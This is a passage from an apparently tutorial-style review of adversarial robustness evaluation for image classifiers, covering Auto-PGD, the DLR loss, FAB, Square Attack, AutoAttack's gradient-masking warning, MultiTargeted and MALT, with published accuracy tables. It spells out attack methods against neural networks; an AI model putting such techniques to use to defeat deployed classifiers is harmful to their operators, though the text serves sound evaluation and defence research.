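$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,\big(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\big) + 0.25\,\big(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move. (Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the attack replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to length 1.)

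The initial step size is $\eta = 2\epsilon$, the full width of each value's allowed range. A step that large always reaches or overshoots the limit, so the projection puts every value with a non-zero gradient at one end of its range. Suppose the budget is eight brightness levels and a value has just moved from its original level to +4. If the gradient now points down, the provisional point is −8, and the new value is $4 + 0.75 \times (-12) + 0.25 \times 4 = -4$. Ordinary PGD with the same step would have moved the value to −8.

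The attack decides whether to halve $\eta$ only at certain checkpoints. If $d_j$ is the length of the interval before the $j$-th checkpoint, as a share of the whole run, then $d_1 = 0.22$ and

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

Each interval is therefore 0.03 shorter than the one before, until the intervals reach a minimum of 0.06. With 100 iterations, they last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

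- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 updates.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition catches searches that cycle without making progress. A search that repeatedly climbs for three steps and falls back on the fourth meets the 75% requirement, but it may never get any higher.

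After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because small steps are most useful near the most promising candidate. If the step size halves at every checkpoint up to iteration 93, it falls from 16 brightness steps to an eighth of one. The checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 iterations reaches its first checkpoint only at iteration 220. Its loss therefore rises more slowly than that of a short run but ends higher.

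Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. The six versions combined three step sizes with and without momentum. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | PGD with its best overall setting | Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
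|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 | 35 of 43 |

The automatic step size lowers the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowers it by four to six. Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with a fixed step of $2\epsilon$. These models' gradients are a poor guide, and a search that keeps taking large steps across the region behaves more like random sampling.

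### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient depends on how large the logits are. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \hat L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes. Anyone can produce this certainty by multiplying all the logits by a large constant. The order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the network makes exactly the same decisions and its true robust accuracy doesn't change. Suppose the first of four classes is correct:

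| Logits | Total probability of the wrong classes | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 0) | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| (40, 20, 10, 0) | about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | −20 | −0.67 |
| (400, 200, 100, 0) | about $10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.67 |

An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless it is rounded to zero. Networks usually run in single precision, a number format that cannot store positive values much below $10^{-45}$, so the gradient in the last row becomes zero. PGD then has no sign to follow and stays where it is.

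Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, to avoid this. If $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq \dots$ are the logits in descending order, the loss is

$$\hat L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

The numerator is the gap that the margin loss uses, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales both gaps equally, and adding a constant changes neither. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't.

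AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at a class $t$:

$$\hat L_{\text{DLR},\,t} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)} .$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. In that case, the original denominator would equal the numerator for any correctly classified image, and the loss would stay at −1.

On one CIFAR-10 network in the study, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the targeted DLR version lowered it to 41.16%. The scale of the logits had made almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient zero. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, ordinary PGD on cross-entropy gave a far more accurate result. The margin loss also depends on scale, though less severely. It was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than five points better.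 The ensemble still includes cross-entropy because it is widely used and worked best on randomised defences.

Targeting one wrong class at a time, as the attack MultiTargeted also does, helped on most datasets. The targeted DLR attack gave a lower figure than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by as much as 12.5 points. Some of that advantage may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. Croce and Hein (2020) switched to targeted versions in August 2020, according to their software documentation, *AutoAttack*, so any earlier "AutoAttack" figure comes from a different ensemble.

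### FAB and Square Attack

Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget. It treats the network as linear near the current image to estimate the distance to the boundary with the target class. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the estimate is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their gradients. If the gap is 2 and the differences add up to 100, the boundary should be about 0.02 away, or five brightness steps. FAB moves towards the estimated boundary while staying close to the original image, then estimates again from the new position.

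The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version compares only two classes at a time. FAB ends on or very near the decision boundary, so a slight change in the network can undo its success. Croce and Hein therefore leave it out when they test randomised models.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the network's output scores. It picks a square at a random position in the image, changes the perturbation inside that square, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error. The squares start large and shrink as the search continues. *Square Attack*, the paper that introduced the method, explains that the perturbation stays approximately at the edge of the allowed region, so the search wastes few queries on small changes. Since the attack uses no gradients,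 gradient masking does not affect it.

### A run on fifty images

In a short example in RobustBench's documentation, Croce and colleagues run the first two kinds of attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network they attack was adversarially trained with extra unlabelled photographs. Its accuracy under the full AutoAttack is 59.53% on all 10,000 test images.

| Evaluation | Images broken by this attack | Images still correct | Accuracy |
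|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 46 | 92% |
| Ordinary PGD, run separately | 17 | 29 | 58% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 19 of 46 | 27 | 54% |
| Then Auto-PGD on DLR | 1 of 27 | 26 | 52% |

The DLR attack ran only on the 27 images still classified correctly after the cross-entropy attack. The software also printed the largest perturbation, 0.03137, which is within the 8/255 limit. The smallest and largest pixel values it printed were 0 and 1, so the images were valid. The two attacks took 17 seconds in total.

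The run shows how to read the output, but 50 images are too few to measure the network's robustness. The gap between 58% and 52% is three images. The standard error at 52% is about seven points, so that result is consistent with the full-test figure of 59.53%.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The reduction exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight.

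The exception was a CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900, plus the 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

Five of the CIFAR-10 defences show how differently the attacks can perform on the same network (accuracy in per cent):

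| Defence | Clean | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Control of the network's level sets | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
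| A new loss in place of cross-entropy | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first network, combining all four attacks broke one more image than the DLR attack alone. On the network with bilateral adversarial training, the combination gave a figure more than two points lower than the best single attack did. The DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. Cross-entropy fell behind by as much as 89 points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59.

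Weak attacks don't fully account for every reduction. Some papers had published figures for only a subset of the test images, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks themselves, but neither is likely to explain drops of thirty points. The study also covered nine combinations of randomised models and budgets. The gradient-based attacks averaged 20 gradients at every step for three of them, and ran without averaging for the other six, where the randomness had little influence. All nine figures fell, seven by more than ten points.

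One MNIST model had a certified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so its figure was at most 0.64 points too high. But the model's developers had trained it to be easy to certify, so the result is weak evidence of how close AutoAttack's figures are for the CIFAR-10 models.

More recent papers show similar gaps between PGD and AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 defence under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. For one training method in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowers accuracy from 31.42% to 30.86%, while AutoAttack lowers it to 24.86%. A PGD result can therefore be several points too high even when adding more steps barely lowers it.

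### What the warning means

A white-box attack has all the information a black-box attack has, plus the gradients. If Square Attack, which is black-box, breaks many images that the gradient-based attacks could not, the gradients were probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues had already listed this pattern as a sign of overestimated robustness. Croce and colleagues added an automatic check for it to AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images in 10,000) after the white-box attacks have finished. RobustBench then marks the model's entry as potentially unreliable, and an evaluator should try an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence.

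A flagged figure is still a valid upper bound, but the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

A warning can also appear when the figure is nearly right. In the 2020 study, before the check existed, Square Attack alone gave a lower figure than any single white-box attack on eight of the nine MNIST models. Most gaps exceeded a point, so the rule would probably have flagged nearly all eight models. One of the eight was the model whose AutoAttack figure was at most 0.64 points too high. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, and only one of its entries was flagged when Croce and colleagues described the benchmark.

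The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because the check works only if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient-based attacks fail. A defence that defeats both the white-box attacks and random search triggers no warning, however many adversarial examples remain. The software has separate checks for models that break RobustBench's restrictions, such as randomised ones.

### The k-winners-take-all network

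The flagged entry was the k-winners-take-all network in the last row of the table. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed the defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They aimed to give the network gradients that would be useless to an attacker, which would make adversarial examples "evasive" rather than remove them.

Their method replaces the ReLUs with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose a layer outputs (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50) and $k = 2$. The next layer receives (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, the next layer receives (3.00, 0, 2.02, 0) instead. A unit in that layer with weights (1, 1, −1, 0) would drop from 5.01 to 0.98. With a ReLU, the same change would move the unit's value by only 0.02.

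Such jumps can set off others in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that, when weights are random, wider layers need smaller changes to the input to alter the set of winners. A gradient is accurate only up to the next jump, which is a very short distance away. They argued that training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes. They tested the defence against PGD and several other white-box attacks, and it outperformed ReLU networks every time.

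For a DenseNet-121, a standard type of image classifier, the published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4% at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Later attacks on the same network gave much lower figures:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD on DLR, targeted | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 18.50% |
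| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |

FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at the clean value of 79.28%. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary linearly, which has little meaning for a network full of jumps. Square Attack, run after the gradient-based attacks, lowered accuracy by more than ten further points, over fifty times the threshold for the warning. Croce and colleagues followed up with the simplest adaptive attack, running Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

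AutoAttack had already shown that the published figure was far too high, but its own figure was at least 11 points too high.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed a stronger attack on the same defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked a different network, a ResNet-18 that combined k-winners-take-all with adversarial training and had a published accuracy of 50.0%. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a few clean images and found that it stayed roughly flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. The gradient missed these jumps because it described only the slope of each flat stretch.

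To solve this, they measured the average slope over a wider area. At each step, the attack sampled 20,000 random perturbations around the current image, in pairs of opposite sign, with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging over them smoothed out the jumps and revealed a direction in which the loss rose overall. After 100 steps, the network's robust accuracy was 0.16%. The robust accuracy of a second ResNet-18, without adversarial training, fell from a published 13.1% to zero.

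The 0.16% result shows that the defence can leave a network with almost no robustness even after adversarial training, which normally provides a good deal. It doesn't give the robust accuracy of the DenseNet-121, which could be anywhere between zero and 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that k-winners-take-all made adversarial training worse. Their attack needs about two million random samples per image, and few evaluators would run it without a reason to suspect the gradients.

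### Run time and random seeds

AutoAttack uses random starting points, and Square Attack makes random choices throughout, so two runs can give different figures. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on four models, using one Tesla V100 graphics card:

| Dataset and norm | Network | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation, points | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 |
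| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 |

A standard deviation of 0.016 points corresponds to fewer than two of the 10,000 test images. That is far below the half-point standard error that comes from the choice of test images, and chance alone should rarely trigger the 0.2-point warning. But similar results across seeds don't show that the figure is close to the true value, because the four runs could all miss the same adversarial examples and give a figure that is too high.

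Robust models take longest to test, because the images that survive go through all four attacks. Many researchers therefore use fewer images, such as the 1,024 in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), and accept a larger standard error.

The software used for an attack can affect the result much more than the seed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack was scored by how closely its curve of accuracy against perturbation size matched the best result from all the attacks combined, with 100% as a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such differences often came from details like the loss function or the number of restarts. A paper that reports an "Auto-PGD" figure should therefore name the code it used.

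### Cheaper versions and possible replacements

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) examined in *Less is More* how much each attack contributes. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks, three of them from RobustBench's list of robust models and one with k-winners-take-all. The table converts their $\ell_\infty$ results into robust accuracy. Its last column gives the average number of forward and backward passes per image for the WideResNet:

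| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% | 196 |
| Adding Auto-PGD, DLR | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% | 1,440 |
| Adding FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% | 3,290 |
| Adding Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% | 6,683 |

On the three robust networks, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most one more image in 1,000 but took more than three quarters of the computing time. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for models suspected of gradient masking.

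This saves a lot of time, but AutoAttack also uses Square Attack to detect gradient masking. Without it, an evaluator of the k-winners-take-all network would have reported 24.4% and seen no warning. The shorter ensemble makes sense for comparing many versions of a well-understood method during development. For a new defence, evaluators could save time by dropping FAB and keep a rough form of the check by running Square Attack on a sample of the surviving images.

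The results also help explain the half-point gap between the shortened AutoAttack in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* and the leaderboard. The shortened version omits FAB, but FAB adds so little on robust networks that most of the gap probably came from other changes, such as using fewer steps.

Other attacks could in principle replace Auto-PGD. In the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD were also in the most effective group, and PDPGD required less computation than Auto-PGD, especially on ImageNet. But the comparison scores attacks on finding small perturbations across a range of perturbation budgets. A leaderboard needs the attack that makes the model misclassify the most images at one fixed budget, and that may be a different attack. Croce and colleagues say they will change the standard evaluation if a new attack without tunable settings consistently outperforms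 AutoAttack on many models with similar computation. Researchers have also proposed ensembles that stay within a fixed number of queries.

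## Adding MultiTargeted and how a hybrid evaluation lowers the figure

Evaluators who want a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than AutoAttack gives can run another attack as well and count an image as broken if either attack breaks it. For CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the most common addition is MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn. Gowal and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 paper on surrogate losses.

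### One loss for each wrong class

For an image with correct class $y$, MultiTargeted uses a separate surrogate loss for every wrong class $t$:

$$\hat L_t = z_t - z_y .$$

This difference is positive when class $t$ has a higher logit than the correct class, so the model errs exactly when at least one of the differences is positive. The margin loss is simply the largest of them. PGD on the margin loss therefore pursues whichever wrong class is ahead at the current point, while MultiTargeted keeps to one target for a whole run. The attack works as follows:

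1. Choose a target class and a random starting point within the budget.
2. Take $K$ gradient steps that raise $\hat L_t$, projecting back into the allowed region after each one.
3. Check the model's prediction after every step. If any wrong class wins, even one that was not the target, count the image as broken and stop.
4. Otherwise, repeat from new starting points until the target has had $N_i$ runs, then move on to the next target.

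With $T$ targets, attacking an image that survives takes $K \times N_i \times T$ gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps and 20 runs for each of the nine wrong classes come to 36,000. The same settings on ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, would take almost four million steps per image. Gowal and colleagues therefore allow the attack to target only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image.

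### A slope that leads the wrong way

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how PGD can miss an adversarial example that MultiTargeted finds. There are three classes, class 0 is correct, and the attacker can change a single number by $\delta$, between −1 and 1. To make it concrete, suppose the logit differences are

$$\hat L_1 = -1 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad \hat L_2 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta .$$

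Class 1 never wins, because $\hat L_1$ reaches only −0.5 at $\delta = 1$, but class 2 wins at the other end, where $\hat L_2$ is 0.5. The margin loss is the higher of the two lines, so it forms a V with its lowest point at $\delta = 0$.

If its steps are too small to jump across the V, PGD on the margin loss climbs whichever side it starts on. From a negative start it moves left and finds the error. From a positive start it moves right, towards class 1, and stops at a point that the model still classifies correctly. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. MultiTargeted uses one run for each wrong class. The run for class 1 fails, but the run for class 2 always succeeds because $\hat L_2$ rises to the left from every starting point.

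In a more extreme version of the example, two restarts of PGD succeed only 25% of the time. A single run then succeeds about 13% of the time, and PGD would need 33 restarts to reach a 99% success rate.

### The theorem for locally linear models

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best possible attack if the model is linear throughout the set of allowed inputs and that set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With $C$ classes, the attack needs only $C-1$ runs, one for each wrong class.

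The proof rests on the fact that two maximums can be taken in either order:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \max_{t \neq y}\ \hat L_t(\delta) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \hat L_t(\delta).$$

The left side is the highest margin loss within the budget, which PGD tries to find. The right side splits the task into one search per wrong class. The equality holds for any model, but each search is easy when the model is linear. A linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its global maximum, so gradient ascent reaches the global maximum from any starting point, given enough steps. Gradient ascent on the margin loss can get stuck at a lower local maximum, even for a linear model, because the margin loss is then the maximum of several linear functions.

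For a model that meets the conditions, a failed MultiTargeted attack would prove that the image is robust, but real networks meet them only approximately. Gowal and colleagues also constructed examples with non-convex sets, in which either attack can be the more likely to succeed.

To see how often the problem arises, they generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input, and gave PGD two restarts. PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the breakable inputs and MultiTargeted on all of them. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when one was, which implies that about half of the breakable inputs had a single reachable class. PGD's disadvantage should therefore be greatest on good classifiers, which confuse an image with few other classes.

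### Results with equal computation

The main comparison gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD separately for each model but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted, which if anything favoured PGD. They tested the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues, and a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent:

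| Model | Budget | Steps per image | PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD+MT | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 | 44.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.07 | 53.05 |
| MNIST, Mądry | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.36 | 88.18 |

On the two CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted broke 46 and 63 more images than PGD did. Changing the loss was more effective than adding computation. A tuned PGD attack with 1,000 gradient steps per image had already lowered the TRADES model's accuracy to 54.05%. Using 180 times as many steps lowered it by another 0.35 points, and switching to MultiTargeted with that larger number of steps lowered it by a further 0.63 points.

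The other CIFAR-10 experiments gave similar results. Across four models, MultiTargeted with one run per class did better than PGD with hundreds of restarts. Targeting only the top two classes clearly beat PGD on all but the Mądry model.

Gowal and colleagues tested an ImageNet network with and without added "denoising" blocks, at a budget of 16/255. With PGD, the blocks appeared to make the network more robust, but with MultiTargeted the two versions were about equally robust. The test used only 1,000 images, so it could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

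### Why plain PGD wins on MNIST

On MNIST, by contrast, PGD broke 22 more images than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues explain this by how far each model departs from linearity. Starting from many points helps when the loss surface has many local peaks. PGD had 1,800 runs on a single loss, while MultiTargeted divided its runs among nine losses, with 200 for each wrong class.

To measure linearity, they computed the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images. A linear model has the same gradient at every point, so the more the gradients differ in direction, the less linear the model is. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 models were closer to linear than the MNIST ones. The perturbation budgets probably contribute to the difference, since the MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and a network's gradients can change more over a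 larger region.

They then compared three MNIST models, of which the smallest was the closest to linear:

| MNIST model | PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 20 runs per class | MultiTargeted, 180 runs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Their own, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Their own, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The attacks in the first two columns of results used equal computation. MultiTargeted outperformed PGD only on the small model, as expected from the explanation. With nine times as many runs, it roughly matched PGD on the other two. Three models are a small sample, and the small network differs from the others in more than its linearity.

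Croce and Hein provide further support with a different attack, their targeted DLR attack. It did worse than the untargeted version on six of nine MNIST models, but better on all but one of the models for other datasets. The exception was the k-winners-take-all network, which a linear approximation fits very poorly because of the network's sudden jumps.

Because neither PGD nor MultiTargeted is always better, Gowal and colleagues also tried PGD+MT, which cycles through the nine logit differences and the ordinary margin loss. The tenth loss adds about 11% to the computation. PGD+MT broke two more images than MultiTargeted on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model and no more on the TRADES model. On MNIST it broke seven more than MultiTargeted but still fewer than PGD alone, and a few extra restarts could account for the gain.

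### The AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted protocol

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust models and evaluated them with a mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used the same sequence:

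| Order | Attack | Loss | Restarts | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD | Cross-entropy | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD | DLR | 5 | 100 |
| 3 | MultiTargeted | Margin | 10 | 200 |

Both papers call this combination AA+MT, but it leaves out AutoAttack's FAB and Square Attack, and its DLR stage appears to be the untargeted version that AutoAttack used before August 2020. The two Auto-PGD stages take up to 1,000 gradient steps per image. The published description does not specify whether MultiTargeted's ten restarts are a total, which would add 2,000 steps, or are run for each wrong class, which would add 18,000 on CIFAR-10.

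The hybrid is a much harder test than a short PGD attack. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues compared six training methods on CIFAR-10. Under 40 steps of PGD, adversarial training with the margin loss ranked first, with 54.72% accuracy. The hybrid lowered its accuracy to 48.79%, which put it fifth. A version of TRADES that used cross-entropy in its training attack moved into first place, falling only from 54.19% to 52.76%. The largest drop was for a large network trained with another method, from 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD to 60.63% under the hybrid.

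The hybrid is not reliably stronger than AutoAttack. The two papers give both figures for eight CIFAR-100 models, and the hybrid's figure is 0.42 to 0.82 points higher for all eight. One large network has 36.88% under AutoAttack and 37.70% under the hybrid. This is probably because the hybrid lacks the targeted DLR attack, which in Croce and Hein's study lowered the figures for two CIFAR-100 models by one to three points more than the untargeted version did. If MultiTargeted used ten restarts in total, it could also have targeted only about a tenth of the 99 wrong classes.

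An evaluator who wants the lowest bound should therefore run both suites in full.

### Eleven rows on the leaderboard

An archived copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$, with entries up to 2024, has eleven models whose best known robust accuracy comes from the hybrid evaluation. Four are from the 2020 paper, four from Rebuffi and colleagues, and three from a 2021 follow-up paper on training with generated images.

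| Paper | Network | Added training images | AutoAttack | Hybrid | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 66.58% | 66.56% | 2 |
| Follow-up | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 66.11% | 66.10% | 1 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 65.88% | 65.87% | 1 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-106-16 | Generated | 64.64% | 64.58% | 6 |
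| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 64.25% | 64.20% | 5 |
| Follow-up | WideResNet-28-10 | Generated | 63.44% | 63.38% | 6 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 62.80% | 62.76% | 4 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Generated | 60.75% | 60.73% | 2 |
| Follow-up | PreActResNet-18 | Generated | 58.63% | 58.50% | 13 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.20% | 57.14% | 6 |
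| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 56.86% | 56.82% | 4 |

The drops range from 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test images, with a median of four images. AutoAttack's results vary by up to about two images between random seeds, so a second run of AutoAttack might have produced some of the smallest drops.

These rows overstate how often the hybrid wins, because RobustBench leaves out results that are no lower than AutoAttack's. But the list also omits some lower results. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues tested two models by other researchers and got 53.38% where AutoAttack had given 53.42%, and 59.47% where it had given 59.53%. The archived leaderboard still lists AutoAttack's figures as the best known for both models.

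The difference between two percentages also doesn't show how many images only one of the attacks broke. If the hybrid broke ten images that AutoAttack missed, and AutoAttack broke eight that the hybrid missed, the hybrid's figure would be only two images lower than AutoAttack's. Counting an image as broken if either attack broke it would lower the figure by another eight images.

Even a tiny drop can change a model's ranking. The four-image drop for the 2020 WideResNet-28-10 moved it below a model with 62.79%. The leaderboard has no evaluation of that model beyond AutoAttack, and the hybrid might have lowered its figure too.

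### Does AutoAttack already cover the right classes?

The drops may be small because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, so MultiTargeted can add only more steps, more restarts and a different loss.

Stage-by-stage results from Rebuffi and colleagues fit this explanation. On seven of their $\ell_\infty$ models, between 61.01% and 69.44% of the images were still classified correctly after Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. The targeted DLR attack then succeeded on another 233 to 340 images per model, and FAB and Square Attack together added at most two more. The hybrid's final count of correctly classified images was at most 11 below AutoAttack's.

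AutoAttack gives robust accuracies of 44.04% for the older Mądry CIFAR-10 model and 53.08% for the older TRADES model. Each figure is within one image of MultiTargeted's result, and AutoAttack needed only about a hundredth as many gradient steps.

If coverage of the classes matters, AutoAttack should miss more on datasets where it aims at only a small share of them. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. AutoAttack picks the wrong classes with the highest logits, but a class with a lower logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises faster. Their attack, MALT, ranks the classes by an estimated distance:

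$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is the gap and the denominator is how fast it closes. If class A trails by 2 and gains at a rate of 50, its distance is 0.04. If class B trails by 6 but gains at a rate of 300, its distance is 0.02, so B is the better target despite its lower logit. MALT computes this distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD on the nine with the smallest distances. The formula is exact for linear models under the $\ell_2$ norm. For the $\ell_\infty$ budgets in the experiments, the matching denominator would be the sum of the absolute values, so a better ranking may be possible.

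MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. It broke between zero and seven more images out of 10,000 on four CIFAR-100 models, and between one and three more out of 5,000 on five ImageNet models. For two of the extra ImageNet images, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, outside the nine that AutoAttack tries. For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues counted only gains from targets that AutoAttack had not tried, to rule out random variation as the cause.

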